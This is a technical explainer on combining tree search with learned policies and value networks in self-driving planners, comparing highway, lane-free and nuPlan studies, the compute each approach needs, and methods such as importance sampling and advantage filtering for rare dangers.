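Under UCT, braking scores as high as keeping the lane. With a prior of only 0.10, it scores far below the other two actions, so the search runs its next simulations on those.

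The bonus shrinks quickly as visits accumulate, so in a long search the choice of action depends mainly on the mean returns, which can outweigh a wrong prior. A short search may end before it corrects a wrong prior. Suppose braking has a prior of 1 per cent and a starting value of 0.60, while the best alternative scores 0.75. The bonus for braking is 0.005 · √(N(s) + 1), so the search needs about 900 simulations before it first tries braking.

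The network also replaces the rollout. When the search adds a new situation to the tree, it uses V(s) as that situation's value instead of simulating the rest of the drive. On an empty road, the network trained by Hoel and colleagues gave every lane the maximum value, 20, when the truck was far from the exit. Close to the exit, the value fell in every lane except the rightmost. With these values, the search needs only one or two simulated steps to show that moving right is useful, whereas plain search has to simulate the truck all the way to the exit.

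### How the search trains the network

Training takes place in simulation. For each decision, the algorithm runs a guided search, in this case with 2,000 simulations, and converts the root's visit counts into probabilities π(a). The car draws its action from these probabilities. After the drive, the algorithm works out the discounted return *z* that the car received from each step onwards. If the drive stopped only because time ran out, the network's estimate for the last situation stands in for the rest. The algorithm stores each situation with its π and *z*, and trains the network on random samples from this memory to reduce the loss

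ℓ = c₁ (z − V(s))² − c₂ Σ π(a) log P(s,a) + c₃ ‖θ‖²

The first term moves the value estimate towards the return that the car received. The second moves the priors towards the search's visit probabilities. The last keeps the network's weights θ small, which reduces overfitting. Suppose the priors for keeping the lane, moving left and braking are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, but the search gives them 30, 65 and 5 per cent of its visits. The second term is then 1.07c₂. Its minimum is 0.79c₂, reached when the priors equal the visit shares, so training raises the prior for moving left. In a similar situation later, the search starts with that action and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

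If the network gave high prior probabilities to the wrong actions from the start, the search might never find better ones. The algorithm therefore mixes random noise into the priors during training, with a weight of 25 per cent.

Each step gives the network more to learn from with search than with PPO, because a search result compares all the actions, while PPO learns only about the action taken. Hoel and colleagues needed about 100,000 decisions, or 20 hours of simulated driving, to train their agent, roughly a tenth of what their earlier DQN agent had needed for a similar highway task. However, each decision took far more computation because it required up to 2,000 simulations.

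### The highway tests of 2019

A Go program can practise against itself because the rules are fixed, both players can see the board, and the opponent has the same aim. Motorway driving has none of these features, so Hoel and colleagues trained the network among simulated drivers that followed the IDM and MOBIL models, and combined the guided search with progressive widening and a particle filter.

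They then tested the trained system on the truck's exit task:

| Driver | Test drives that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 14% |
| IDM, moving right whenever safe | 54% |
| Plain search, 2,000 simulations | 70% |
| Guided search, 10 simulations | about 70% |
| Guided search, 2,000 simulations | 100% |

Guidance thus reduced the number of simulations needed for a 70 per cent success rate by a factor of 200. With all 2,000 simulations, the system also solved the case that plain search had failed, in which the truck had to slow down first. Each test consisted of 100 drives, so a system with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

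The network did surprisingly badly alone, given that every successful run used it. Hoel and colleagues point out that a single poor choice can make the truck miss the exit. The way the network learns may also contribute, though this is an inference. The drive takes more than 50 decisions, only three of which have to start a lane change, and on a fairly clear road it matters little which three. If the searches used for training changed lanes at varying moments, the network might learn to assign, say, an 80 per cent probability to keeping its lane and 20 per cent to moving right at every decision. Without search, the truck always takes the most probable action, so it would never move right. A search of ten simulations can correct this by comparing the values of the two lanes.

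In the second test, the truck only had to make good progress for 200 steps on a motorway without an exit. The network alone drove faster than the IDM/MOBIL driver. Combined with search, it did better with about 30 simulations than plain search did with 2,000, and it did not improve beyond 1,000. The combination also drove more steadily than plain search. It changed lanes less than half as often, and changes to the cruise-control settings made up 5 per cent of its actions, compared with 26 per cent for plain search.

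The experiment favoured search because the planner's traffic model matched the simulator, so looking further ahead did not compound errors as it would on a real road. The tests also did not measure collision avoidance, because the truck could not cause a crash. Before each decision, a rule removed any lane change that would force the truck or the car behind it to brake too hard, and IDM never runs into the car in front. Plain search used the same value of *c* as guided search, although the two formulas differ, and a value chosen for plain search might have raised its result of 70 per cent.

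### Guidance from a network trained only once

In January 2026, Peridis and colleagues published simulations of lane-free traffic in which collisions were possible. They used a simpler procedure than the AlphaGo Zero loop. Plain search first chose the cars' actions, using 1,000 simulations per decision, and a network learned to predict those choices. The network then guided new searches, but they did not train it further on the results. Because the network had no value output, the search still relied on random rollouts. The selection rule added a bonus based on the network's priors, C · P(s,a)/(N(s,a) + 1), to the usual UCT score.

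The figures are average collisions per simulated hour, and both kinds of search take account of cars ahead and behind:

| Simulations per decision | 5,400 vehicles/h: plain → guided | 9,400 vehicles/h: plain → guided | 12,000 vehicles/h: plain → guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 → 114 | 112 → 121 | 385 → 401 |
| 50 | 27 → 30 | 39 → 44 | 64 → 95 |
| 100 | 7.6 → 0 | 11 → 6.4 | 17 → 10 |
| 200 | 2.6 → 0 | 4.6 → 0 | 9.2 → 0 |
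| 500 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Without search, the network had 22, 35 and 61 collisions at the three traffic levels. In the lightest traffic, guided search eliminated collisions with 100 simulations, while plain search had a few with 200 and none with 500. Average speed barely changed.

With 30 or 50 simulations, guidance made the results slightly worse, although most of these differences are within the variation between runs. Peridis and colleagues attribute the decline to training the network on data from much longer searches. In the lightest traffic, guided search with 30 simulations had five times as many collisions as the network alone. Thirty simulations try each of the 15 actions only about twice, and two random rollouts are too little evidence to overrule a trained network.

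The design by Hoel and colleagues avoids this problem. It has no random rollouts, and a search of one simulation returns the action the network rates highest. A car may run out of time to search, so it needs to be able to fall back on the learned policy in this way.

### Guidance from a policy trained by other means

*Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) notes that a search can in principle be guided by any policy and value networks trained in the same environment, such as those of a PPO agent, instead of networks trained in the AlphaGo Zero loop.

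Tomov and colleagues combined tree search with a learned policy in their planner for speed control. They used PPO to train a small network for 40 million steps in simulations where the car followed others that cruised, stopped hard, crept along in queues or cut in. In the tree search, this network could supply the priors, choose the actions in rollouts or estimate the values. In all three roles, it tended to make the car more cautious, so that it had fewer collisions but made less progress than with a search that used equal priors.

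The network received information only about the self-driving car and the vehicle directly in front, so it could not tell when a car in the next lane was about to cut in. Tomov and colleagues suspect that this is why it learned to hold back all the time. The search had a traffic forecast, so it could avoid slowing the car unless a cut-in was likely. A network with less information than the search can therefore give the search a bias it would not otherwise have. Running the network throughout the search was also too slow for the car, so they chose equal priors and IDM rollouts.

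One planner applies its learned component after the search. It follows the most-visited branches of the tree first and collects the first 100 endings it reaches. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) extends each to eight seconds, giving 100 candidate paths. A network trained on 1,360 hours of expert human driving then picks the most human-like one. In training, it learned to prefer the candidate closest to what the human driver did, among those that would not have hit another vehicle.

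Candidates are collected from the most-visited branches first, so most probably begin with the action the search prefers, such as slowing down, and differ in how abruptly they do it. The search therefore largely determines safety and progress, while the network refines comfort. However, 400 simulations spread over 100 endings provide very little evidence about the later part of any one path.

### DriveRL: checking the next action

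DriveRL, the driving policy in Xiaomi's report *DriveZero* (September 2026), was also trained with PPO, but in a far larger run. Each training drive starts from one of 922,703 scenes recorded for nuPlan. The policy receives the recent movements of up to 95 other road users, the local map, the traffic lights and two points that show where the route leads. Every 0.2 seconds it outputs probability distributions over two continuous actions, the rate of change of acceleration and the rate of change of the steering angle. Half of the training scenes replay the recorded traffic, and in the other half IDM controls the other vehicles. The reward consists of penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, a bonus for reaching the goal, and a small reward at each step for driving well. The per-step reward is the product of six scores, including comfort, speed and time to collision, so a good score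 on one cannot make up for a very bad score on another.

Normally the car takes the most probable action. With test-time search, it checks alternatives first:

1. The planner takes the most probable action and draws 63 others from the policy's distributions.
2. It simulates each of the 64 candidates for five steps, or one second. The candidate determines only the first step, and the policy's most probable actions determine the other four. The other vehicles keep their current acceleration and rate of turn, within limits.
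3. It scores each candidate by r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵V(s₅), where γ is 0.99 and V is the critic from PPO training. If the car crashes or leaves the road, all later terms drop out.
4. It switches to the best alternative only if that scores at least 0.03 more than the most probable action.

This procedure reranks first actions and builds no tree. It never compares different second or third actions, so it cannot find a plan that starts with two unusual choices in a row. It can only improve the next 0.2 seconds, assuming the policy drives normally afterwards, although the car repeats the procedure at every step.

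A perfect second of driving brings a reward of about 0.045, unless the car reaches its goal, while a collision brings a penalty of 1. The critic's term can be much larger than 0.045, because perfect driving without end would be worth about 0.91. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the critic, unless a candidate leads the car to crash, leave the road or reach the goal within one second. The margin of 0.03 is two thirds of the reward for a perfect second, so a slightly smoother second is not enough to change the car's action.

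The search raised the mean nuPlan score from 93.01 to 93.57. The hard scenarios are in the middle two rows:

| Test set and traffic | Policy alone | With search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, recorded | 95.16 | 95.54 | +0.38 |
| Val14, reactive | 94.25 | 94.53 | +0.28 |
| Test14-hard, recorded | 89.97 | 91.13 | +1.16 |
| Test14-hard, reactive | 89.18 | 89.15 | −0.03 |
| Test14-random, recorded | 94.50 | 95.93 | +1.43 |
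| Test14-random, reactive | 95.00 | 95.12 | +0.12 |

Using more candidates generally raised the mean score, by 0.11 points with eight, 0.39 with 32 and 0.56 with 64. But in the hard reactive scenarios, the score stayed slightly below that of the policy alone for every number of candidates.

Changes in just a few scenarios could produce gains this small. Test14-hard has 272 scenarios, so turning three complete failures into perfect drives would raise its score by about 1.1 points. Other changes had effects of similar size. When *DriveZero* gave the same policy two copies of the nearer route point instead of one near and one far point, the policy's score on the hard recorded scenarios rose by 0.77 without any search, though the mean over all six tests hardly changed.

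The policy was trained with IDM vehicles like those in the reactive tests, so these tests do not show whether search would help among drivers who behave differently, where it might be more useful.

Search also cannot correct flaws in the reward it uses for scoring. DriveRL's reward contains no term for red lights, so the search does not directly favour stopping at one. In a separate experiment with smaller training runs, a policy that received the state of the lights drove through red in 3.9 per cent of scenes where the human driver had obeyed the signal. Adding a red-light penalty in training cut this to 2.0 per cent but lowered all the nuPlan scores, which do not count such violations.

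### Search during training only

A car can also benefit from search that is used only during training. *Factor Drive* (Huang, She and colleagues, 2026) uses tree search to find better training examples for a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and generates text. The model receives four recent images from the front camera, along with the car's motion and a navigation command. It writes two to five reasoning steps, for example about lane boundaries or a crossing pedestrian, then states a decision and lists eight of the car's future positions, covering four seconds.

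Each branch of the tree is one of these written steps, so the search explores lines of reasoning rather than simulated traffic. It completes the text from a branch, scores the resulting path and passes the reward back up the tree. The selection rule again combines the mean reward with a prior, derived from the probability the model assigns to the step. For each scene, the search runs at most six simulations, with up to eight candidate continuations each, to a depth of at most five steps. Huang and colleagues use it only on scenes where the model did badly after its first stage of training. There were 4,910 of these in NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans in recorded traffic that does not react.

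The best search result becomes one of eight responses in a group used for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO that needs no critic. GRPO computes a response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If all eight responses to a scene have a reward of 0.5, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If search finds one response with a reward of 0.9, that response gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4 each. Search is therefore most useful in scenes where ordinary sampling produces only poor responses.

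Search added little to the final score. The model scored 88.4 out of 100 on NAVSIM before reinforcement learning, 90.7 after ordinary GRPO, and 91.0 after GRPO with search, so search accounted for 0.3 of the 2.6 points gained. Some of that 0.3 may have come simply from trying more responses, since six simulations can produce 48 of them. Xiaomi's camera-based planner, which learned by copying paths driven by DriveRL, scored 94.8 on the same benchmark.

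### Why did search add so much in 2019 and so little in 2026?

Search raised the success rate of the learned policy from 14 to 100 per cent in the exit task, but raised DriveRL's mean score by only about half a point. The two experiments differ in almost everything that could matter:

| | Exit task, 2019 | DriveRL, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving experience in training | about a day | about 330 years |
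| Policy without search | reached the exit in 14% of drives | outscored the recorded human drivers |
| Main aim | an exit 1,000 metres ahead | safe, steady driving for 15 seconds |
| Search per decision | tree, 2,000 simulations | 64 first actions, five steps each |
| Model of other drivers | same as in the test | constant acceleration and rate of turn |

No study has varied these factors one at a time, so any explanation is partly inference.

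Task length is the best-supported explanation for why search helps more in some tests than in others, because Hoel and colleagues used the same method and the same kind of traffic in both of their tests. Search made a large difference when the truck had to prepare for a distant exit and a much smaller one when it only had to make progress. They say this is because the exit requires a longer plan and a mistake there means failure instead of a few lost seconds. On nuPlan, DriveRL receives new route points at every step, which probably removes much of the need to plan far ahead.

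A stronger policy also leaves search less to correct. PPO and the search are both designed to maximize the same return, so search could not improve on a policy that already chose the best action in every situation. The lane-free study supports this explanation and shows that the year of the results doesn't determine how much search helps. Its results are also from 2026, but its network was weak, and search cut collisions from 22 an hour to none in the lightest traffic. DriveRL was much closer to the best achievable driving, at least in the kinds of traffic it had trained on.

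A benchmark ceiling can explain only part of the difference. Scores around 95 on two of the test sets left little room for improvement, but search gained nothing on the hard reactive scenarios, where a score of 89 out of 100 left the most room. Some of the missing points may be impossible for any planner to earn. Others were lost for slow progress, which a one-second simulation is unlikely to fix.

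The traffic model is a better explanation for that result. Averaged over the three test sets, search added 0.99 points among recorded vehicles and 0.12 among reactive ones. The vehicles simulated during search do not respond to the self-driving car. Recorded vehicles don't either, but the reactive vehicles, which are controlled by IDM, do. In reactive traffic, the search may therefore have evaluated the policy's choices with a less accurate model of other drivers than the policy had already learned in training.

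In the earlier cases, the search also had information that the network lacked. The network in the 2019 study received positions and speeds but not the particle filter's estimates of each driver's behavior, and the network used by Tomov and colleagues received no forecast. DriveRL's search adds only a simple projection of movements that the policy can already observe.

DriveRL's small gain therefore does not show that full tree search would add little to a strong policy. A more direct test would combine DriveRL's policy and critic with a tree search that predicts how other drivers react, and run it on tasks such as the motorway exit with early and late versions of the policy. If the gain from search shrank as the policy improved, even on long tasks, the policy's strength would be the main explanation for the gain of only half a point on nuPlan. If the gain stayed large, the short horizon and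 the simple traffic model would be more likely reasons.

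## How much computation do search and learning need?

A full tree search might improve DriveRL's policy more than its one-second check does, but it would have to finish within the 0.2 seconds between two decisions. Training has no such deadline because it takes place in a data centre before the car is on the road, and it can run for days on many machines. A company also pays for training only once, however many cars use the resulting network, whereas search requires a fast enough computer in every car. At five decisions per second, a car would need 180,000 searches in ten hours of driving.

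### Counting the work in one decision

A car that chooses among five actions at each of 20 steps has 5²⁰ possible action sequences, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. A computer that simulated a million sequences per second would need about three years to try them all. Adding a sixth action would multiply the number of sequences by about 38. These counts assume that each action has only one possible outcome, and allowing for more would add to the simulations needed.

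MCTS avoids this growth because the designer decides how many simulations to run. The cost of one decision is then roughly

vehicle updates = simulations × steps per simulation × vehicles

Choosing an action with 2,000 simulations of 20 steps and 20 vehicles requires at most 800,000 updates, each of which computes one vehicle's next position and speed. The search may need fewer because a simulation stops early if the car crashes, and because it can reuse situations already stored in the tree. All 800,000 updates take 80 milliseconds at 0.1 microseconds each, or 0.8 seconds at 1 microsecond each. The longer time slightly exceeds the 0.75-second step in the highway simulations by Hoel and colleagues.

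Tracking what other drivers are like adds little computation. A particle filter with 1,000 guesses for each of the 20 vehicles needs 20,000 updates per step, or 2.5 per cent of the total.

If a value network's estimate replaces the rollout, each simulation adds at most one new step, so 2,000 simulations need no more than 40,000 vehicle updates, a twentieth of what the plain search needs. However, they also need up to 2,000 network evaluations, which would take two seconds at one millisecond each, so the guided search could still be slower than the plain one. Guidance saves time only if it greatly reduces the number of simulations, as it did in the motorway exit task, or if the network can evaluate many situations at once.

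DriveRL's test-time search is much smaller. It simulates 64 candidates for five steps each, or 320 steps in all. In a scene with the maximum of 96 road users, this requires about 31,000 vehicle updates, plus several hundred evaluations of the policy and the critic.

### Why depth costs more time than breadth

A graphics processor (GPU) can apply the same calculation to many inputs at once. DriveRL uses this to simulate the first step of all 64 candidates together, then the second step of all 64, and so on for five rounds. *DriveZero* points out that extra candidates mainly make each round larger, whereas extra steps add rounds. The rounds must run one after another because each step depends on where the vehicles are after the previous one.

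If a round takes 4 milliseconds, five rounds take 20 milliseconds and 20 rounds take 80. Doubling the number of candidates from 64 to 128 might hardly change either time, as long as the processor still has spare capacity.

Peridis and colleagues measured the effect of batching on a desktop computer with a Ryzen 5 3600 processor and an RTX 3060 graphics card. Their network predicts which of 15 actions a long search would choose in a given situation:

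| Situations evaluated together | Layers of the tree covered | Total time | Time per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26 ms | 26 ms |
| 16 | 2 | 30 ms | 1.9 ms |
| 241 | 3 | 44 ms | 0.18 ms |
| 3,616 | 4 | 182 ms | 0.05 ms |

Evaluating 241 situations took less than twice as long as evaluating one. Much of the 26 milliseconds was probably overhead, because the search ran in C++ and had to call a Python program to use the network.

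Peridis and colleagues reached this design in stages. At first, the search called the network each time it selected an action, even in situations it had already evaluated. They then stored the predictions, and later evaluated all 15 successors of a situation together, which was 13 times faster than 15 separate calls. In the final version, the planner builds the first three layers of the tree before the search begins and evaluates all 241 situations in one batch. The search never visits some of these situations, but the single batch is still about ten times faster per prediction than batches of 15.

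The planner can prepare the batch in advance only because each action in its traffic model leads to exactly one next situation. Each situation below the third layer needs a separate call. If each call takes 26 milliseconds, ten would use up the quarter of a second between decisions. A fourth layer in the initial batch would avoid most of these calls but would take 182 milliseconds by itself.

### Running one search on several processors

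Ordinary MCTS is harder to run in parallel than DriveRL's search, because each simulation uses the results of earlier ones to choose its path. If eight processors started at the same moment with the same statistics, they would all follow the same branch.

The simplest solution is to give each processor its own tree and add up the visit counts at the end, so the processors hardly need to communicate. However, eight trees with 250 simulations each are shallower than one tree with 2,000, so this does little for a manoeuvre that needs a long plan. Eight processors can also each run a rollout from the same new situation, which makes the estimate of that situation's value less noisy but doesn't deepen the tree.

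To build one deep tree, the processors have to share it. When one of them enters a branch, the program lowers that branch's score until the result arrives, so that the others are more likely to go elsewhere. The same method lets a guided search collect, say, 32 new situations and send them to the network together, which reduces 2,000 network calls to 63. However, the search chooses many paths before it has the latest results, so it runs some simulations on branches that it would otherwise have abandoned.

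### Stopping early and reusing the tree

MCTS is an anytime method, which means the search can stop whenever the car needs an action and return the one that looks best so far. Essalmi and colleagues give this as a reason why the amount of computation it needs is acceptable for real-time driving. However, the action may be a poor one if the search stops too early.

A partial search in DriveRL, by contrast, is of little use, because no candidate has a complete score until all five rounds have finished. But the policy proposes an action before the search begins, and the car can carry out that action if time runs out.

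In a game, a program can also save time by keeping part of the old search tree. After it moves and its opponent replies, the next search starts from the branch for those two moves. This works less well in traffic. Suppose 1,200 of 2,000 simulations began with keeping the lane. With the progressive widening used by Hoel and colleagues, the search would have spread them over eight possible next situations, or about 150 simulations each. Even if one of those situations closely matched what the other drivers did, the next search could reuse only about 150 simulations.

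A planner that assumes a single outcome per action could keep all 1,200, but only if the other drivers had moved almost exactly as predicted. If someone brakes unexpectedly, the stored values no longer match the traffic. Tree reuse therefore saves the most time in uneventful driving, and less when the car most needs a good decision.

### Measured decision times

Essalmi and colleagues timed three versions of their planner in simulation. Their earlier method, which has no tree, took a median of 52 milliseconds. Adding tree search raised the median to 196 milliseconds, and pruning, which skips some branches, reduced it to 114. They do not name the computer, so the comparison among the three versions is more informative than the times themselves.

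The table adds the network times from Peridis and colleagues and shows how far a car travels in each period:

| Computation | Time | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only, 241 situations | 44 ms | 0.6 m | 1.6 m |
| Earlier planner without a tree | 52 ms | 0.7 m | 1.9 m |
| Tree search with pruning | 114 ms | 1.6 m | 4.1 m |
| Network only, 3,616 situations | 182 ms | 2.5 m | 6.6 m |
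| Tree search without pruning | 196 ms | 2.7 m | 7.1 m |
| Time limit for the tree search | 1,000 ms | 13.9 m | 36.1 m |

These times are better suited to choosing a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, than to handling an emergency. Essalmi and colleagues likewise note that manoeuvre planning can react more slowly than exact path planning.

Computing time is only part of the delay. If a pedestrian steps out just after a search has begun, the planner cannot account for them until the next search. With a new search every quarter of a second and 196 milliseconds per search, the car might take 0.45 seconds to respond. It would travel 6 metres in that time at 50 km/h, and 16 metres at 130 km/h. A planner can allow for its own computing time by starting the search from where the car will be when the search ends, but this does not help with a pedestrian the planner has not yet detected.

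A median also doesn't show how long the slowest decisions take. Essalmi and colleagues found that the version without pruning sometimes got stuck in the tree and took much longer than usual. Pruning reduced this problem, though they acknowledge that it can also remove the best solution. For a car, the longest decision time matters more than the typical one, because the planner has to meet its deadline every time.

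Another limitation is that these searches are small. The planner by Essalmi and colleagues stops at 50 nodes, so 196 milliseconds is about 4 milliseconds per node. At that rate, a tree of 2,000 nodes would take nearly 8 seconds. The planner probably spends most of its time evaluating each situation for safety, comfort and traffic rules, and a faster program could reduce that time. Peridis and colleagues likewise say that their mixture of C++ and Python does not show how fast a proper real-time system would be. Tomov and colleagues ran a search with 400 simulations on a real car, but without the learned policy, which was too slow.

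*DriveZero* reports no decision time for DriveRL's search. The policy has only 5.7 million parameters, so a single evaluation takes little compute, but the search must finish five rounds with up to 64 candidates within 0.2 seconds, alongside the car's other computation.

The camera-based planner that Xiaomi trained from DriveRL has 338 million parameters, about 60 times as many as DriveRL. To run such a network on limited hardware, engineers often store its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which halves the memory but can change the output because of rounding. In Xiaomi's tests, the features from the 16-bit version of an image network had a cosine similarity of 0.893 to the original features, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Limiting the size of certain internal values during training raised the similarity to 0.999.

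### What a training run costs

Gigaflow and DriveRL learned to drive with about the same number of GPU-hours, but they divided them very differently:

| | Gigaflow | DriveRL |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 8 A100 GPUs | 96 GPUs |
| Duration | under 10 days | about 21 hours |
| GPU-hours | under 1,920 | about 2,020 |
| Steps of experience | over 1 trillion | about 52 billion |
| Whose steps count | every road user's | the self-driving car's |
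| Length of a step | 0.3 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Driving time | about 9,500 years | about 330 years |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues estimate that Gigaflow costs under $5 per million kilometres at public cloud prices. At that rate, one complete run of 1.6 billion kilometres costs less than $8,000. This excludes the failed attempts and smaller experiments that lead up to it. Xiaomi's team, for example, also trained four self-play versions of DriveRL for comparison.

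Gigaflow runs efficiently largely because nearly all its work fits into large batches. It runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each, and a single small network chooses the actions for all of them. The simulator divides each lane into pieces one metre long, about 17,000 on an average map, and must find which piece each road user is on. Checking every piece for each of 2.6 million road users would take 44 billion comparisons at every step, so Gigaflow divides the map into a grid and compares each road user only with the pieces in its own grid cell. It also computes in advance what a driver would observe of the map from each location, which avoids repeating that calculation during the simulation.

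Skipping uneventful moments saves further work, because the training algorithm can discard up to 80 per cent of the experience before updating the network.

Using search during training requires more computation. The agent by Hoel and colleagues ran up to 200 million simulations to make its 100,000 training decisions.

### Comparing simulator speeds

Training on this scale became possible only when simulators got faster. According to the research group Emerge Lab, Nocturne, an early self-play simulator, ran at about 2,000 steps per second. Policies trained in it took two days on one GPU to learn to reach their goals 80 per cent of the time. TerraZero, the newest simulator in the table below, is fast enough to run the same number of steps on a single consumer GPU in about ten minutes.

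Wu and colleagues, who built TerraZero, compared it with other simulators that represent road users as lists of positions and speeds. One agent step moves one road user forward by one time step:

| Simulator | Agent steps per second, one consumer GPU | One data-centre GPU | Eight data-centre GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | 2,000 | – | – |
| GPUDrive | 11,000 | 22,000 | – |
| Waymax | – | 319,000 | – |
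| PufferDrive | 320,000 | 745,000 | – |
| TerraZero | 560,000 | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |

The figures for Nocturne and Waymax come from their developers, and Wu and colleagues measured the rest.

Reported simulation speeds depend heavily on how a simulator is set up. *GPUDrive* reports over a million simulation steps per second, about 45 times what Wu and colleagues measured. They attribute the difference to the very large batches used for the higher figure, and say their own setup is more realistic for training. They also list Gigaflow at 530,000 agent steps per second on eight GPUs, but its developers report 4.4 billion steps per hour, or about 1.2 million per second.

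Gigaflow's network makes 7.4 million decisions per second while collecting experience. The rate of 1.2 million also includes the simulation and the learning. The higher rate is a poor guide to how quickly a car would get an answer, because the network reaches it by processing 2.6 million road users in one batch, which takes about a third of a second.

Which simulator is faster can depend on whether speed is measured in steps or in hours of simulated driving. On eight GPUs, TerraZero simulates more than twice as many steps per second as Gigaflow. However, its steps last 0.1 seconds and Gigaflow's last 0.3, so in one second of computing TerraZero produces about 78 hours of driving and Gigaflow about 100. Shorter steps let the policy react sooner, so neither measure is best for every purpose.

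DriveRL produces only about 690,000 steps per second on 96 GPUs, but that figure excludes other road users' steps. If each scene contained 19 other moving road users, including their steps would raise the rate to nearly 14 million. DriveRL's network also needs more computation per step because it processes the recent movements of up to 96 road users instead of a single snapshot of the nearest 20.

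The computation needed to train a policy depends on simulator speed, the number of GPUs, and how long they run. Wu and colleagues used 16 A100 GPUs for their planner, but the total also depends on the running time. OpenGigaflow needs only one GPU instead of Gigaflow's eight, but one GPU running for eight times as long would use about as much computation.

### What camera images add

All of these simulators leave out camera images. Wu and colleagues say that simulators such as CARLA, which render realistic images, reach only tens of frames per second. At 50 frames per second, a trillion steps would take more than 600 years on one machine. A simulator that draws road users as plain boxes can reach about 50,000 agent steps per second, still far slower than simulators that render no images.

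Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expect realistic sensor simulation to make each step of experience require much more computation. They suggest using more machines to keep the training time the same, but that does not reduce the total computation.

Xiaomi's team did not render images during reinforcement learning, because only the camera-based planner, which learns to copy DriveRL's paths, needs them. Training the largest version of that planner took about 610 GPU-hours (38 hours on 16 H20 GPUs), less than a third of what DriveRL needed. The planner learned from 100,000 recorded scenes and 237,000 simulated ones without having to drive in a simulator.

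That total leaves out the earlier training of the image network, which processed about 1.6 billion images, counting repeats. The approach also loses some of the benefit of practice, because the camera-based planner never learns to recover from the errors it makes when it misreads an image.

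## Why are rare dangers hard for these methods, and what has been done about it?

A search with 2,000 simulations per decision brought the truck to its exit in every test drive, but it would miss most rare dangers. For example, a driver in the next lane might swerve without looking in 1 of every 10,000 simulations, causing a crash if the ego vehicle is overtaking. The chance that none of 2,000 simulations contains the swerve is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or 82 per cent. The search would need about 30,000 simulations of overtaking for a 95 per cent chance that at least one contains the crash.

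Missing the crash can change the decision. If overtaking saves time worth 0.05 points and a crash loses 1,000, the risk of a swerve lowers the expected return by 0.1, so the car should stay behind. But in 82 per cent of searches, no rollout contains a crash, and the car overtakes. In the other 18 per cent, at least one of the 2,000 rollouts contains a crash, so the estimated crash rate is at least five times the true rate and the car stays behind.

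Progressive widening makes this worse. With Hoel and colleagues' settings, an action visited 2,000 times can lead to only nine different next situations. If the swerve can happen only in the first step, the chance that it is among those nine is about 0.09 per cent. If it is among them, roughly a ninth of the simulations go there, as if one driver in nine swerved.

### Sampling dangers more often than they occur

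Importance sampling simulates the dangerous event more often than it would really happen, then corrects the average by weighting each rollout. The weight is the outcome's natural probability divided by its probability in the simulation. If the simulator draws the swerve in 10 per cent of rollouts instead of 0.01 per cent, each rollout with a swerve gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001, and each rollout without one gets 0.9999 / 0.9 = 1.111.

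| 2,000 rollouts | Plain sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a swerve in each rollout | 0.01% | 10% |
| Expected number of swerves | 0.2 | 200 |
| Weight of each swerve | 1 | 0.001 |
| Typical error in the estimated crash probability | 224% | 7% |

Both methods give the right probability on average, but plain sampling would need about 2.2 million rollouts to match the precision of importance sampling. Importance sampling also works for hidden road users. A planner can draw the particle with a cyclist behind the van more often than its belief implies, and reduce that particle's weight to compensate.

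However, someone has to choose which events to draw more often, and when. If the simulator gave the driver a 10 per cent chance of swerving at each of 20 steps, only 12 per cent of rollouts would contain no swerve, and each of those would have a weight of about 8. The estimate for ordinary driving would then depend on relatively few rollouts. The natural probability also has to be right. If real drivers swerve once in 1,000 times instead of once in 10,000, a weight of 0.001 makes the estimated danger ten times too small.

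### Why routine driving teaches a policy so little

Deep RL has a similar problem during training. On a clear road, the critic soon predicts the return accurately, so the advantage is close to zero and PPO learns almost nothing from those steps. If only 1 step in 10,000 is dangerous, a batch of 256,000 steps, the size used for Gigaflow, contains about 26 dangerous ones.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore filter Gigaflow's experience before each round of training. The algorithm finds the largest absolute advantage in the new data and keeps a moving average of this maximum across rounds. It then discards every step whose absolute advantage is less than 1 per cent of that average. If the average is 3.0, the threshold is 0.03, so the filter discards a second of steady cruising with an advantage of 0.01 and keeps a near miss with an advantage of −1.2.

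The filter removed about 80 per cent of the steps on average, and more than 90 per cent early in training. If it kept all the dangerous steps, a batch of 256,000 would contain about 128 of them instead of 26. Filtering raised the training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second and led to a better policy. In training runs with about 30 per cent of the full computing budget, the version without the filter levelled off at a substantially lower score on one CARLA benchmark, and failed to reach up to 5 per cent of its goals in time.

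The filter can select only from what has happened in the simulator, and it relies on the critic to do so. If the policy overtakes dangerously but nothing goes wrong, and the critic has never been trained on a crash like the one that could have happened, the outcome should be close to the critic's prediction, so the algorithm may discard the step as routine.

Some of the danger in Gigaflow's simulator comes from inattentive drivers, who make up at most 5 per cent of road users, and drivers who brake suddenly, who make up at most 10 per cent. The training data exclude these drivers' steps, so the policy learns to deal with such drivers rather than imitate them.

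### Training on the hard cases

Developers can also choose the situations in which a policy practises. Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo and Google did this in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), using more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They trained a classifier on 5,600 segments that people had labelled as dangerous and 80,000 labelled as safe, to predict whether Waymo's planner would crash or nearly crash if it drove through a segment in simulation. They then used it to rank 4 million other segments by predicted difficulty.

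Their policy, BC-SAC, combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Its training objective is

expected return + λ × log-probability of the human driver's actions

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward covers only safety. It becomes negative when the car is within a metre of another vehicle or of the road edge, and falls further as the car gets closer. Where recordings are plentiful, imitation teaches the policy how people drive, and in unfamiliar situations the reward has more influence.

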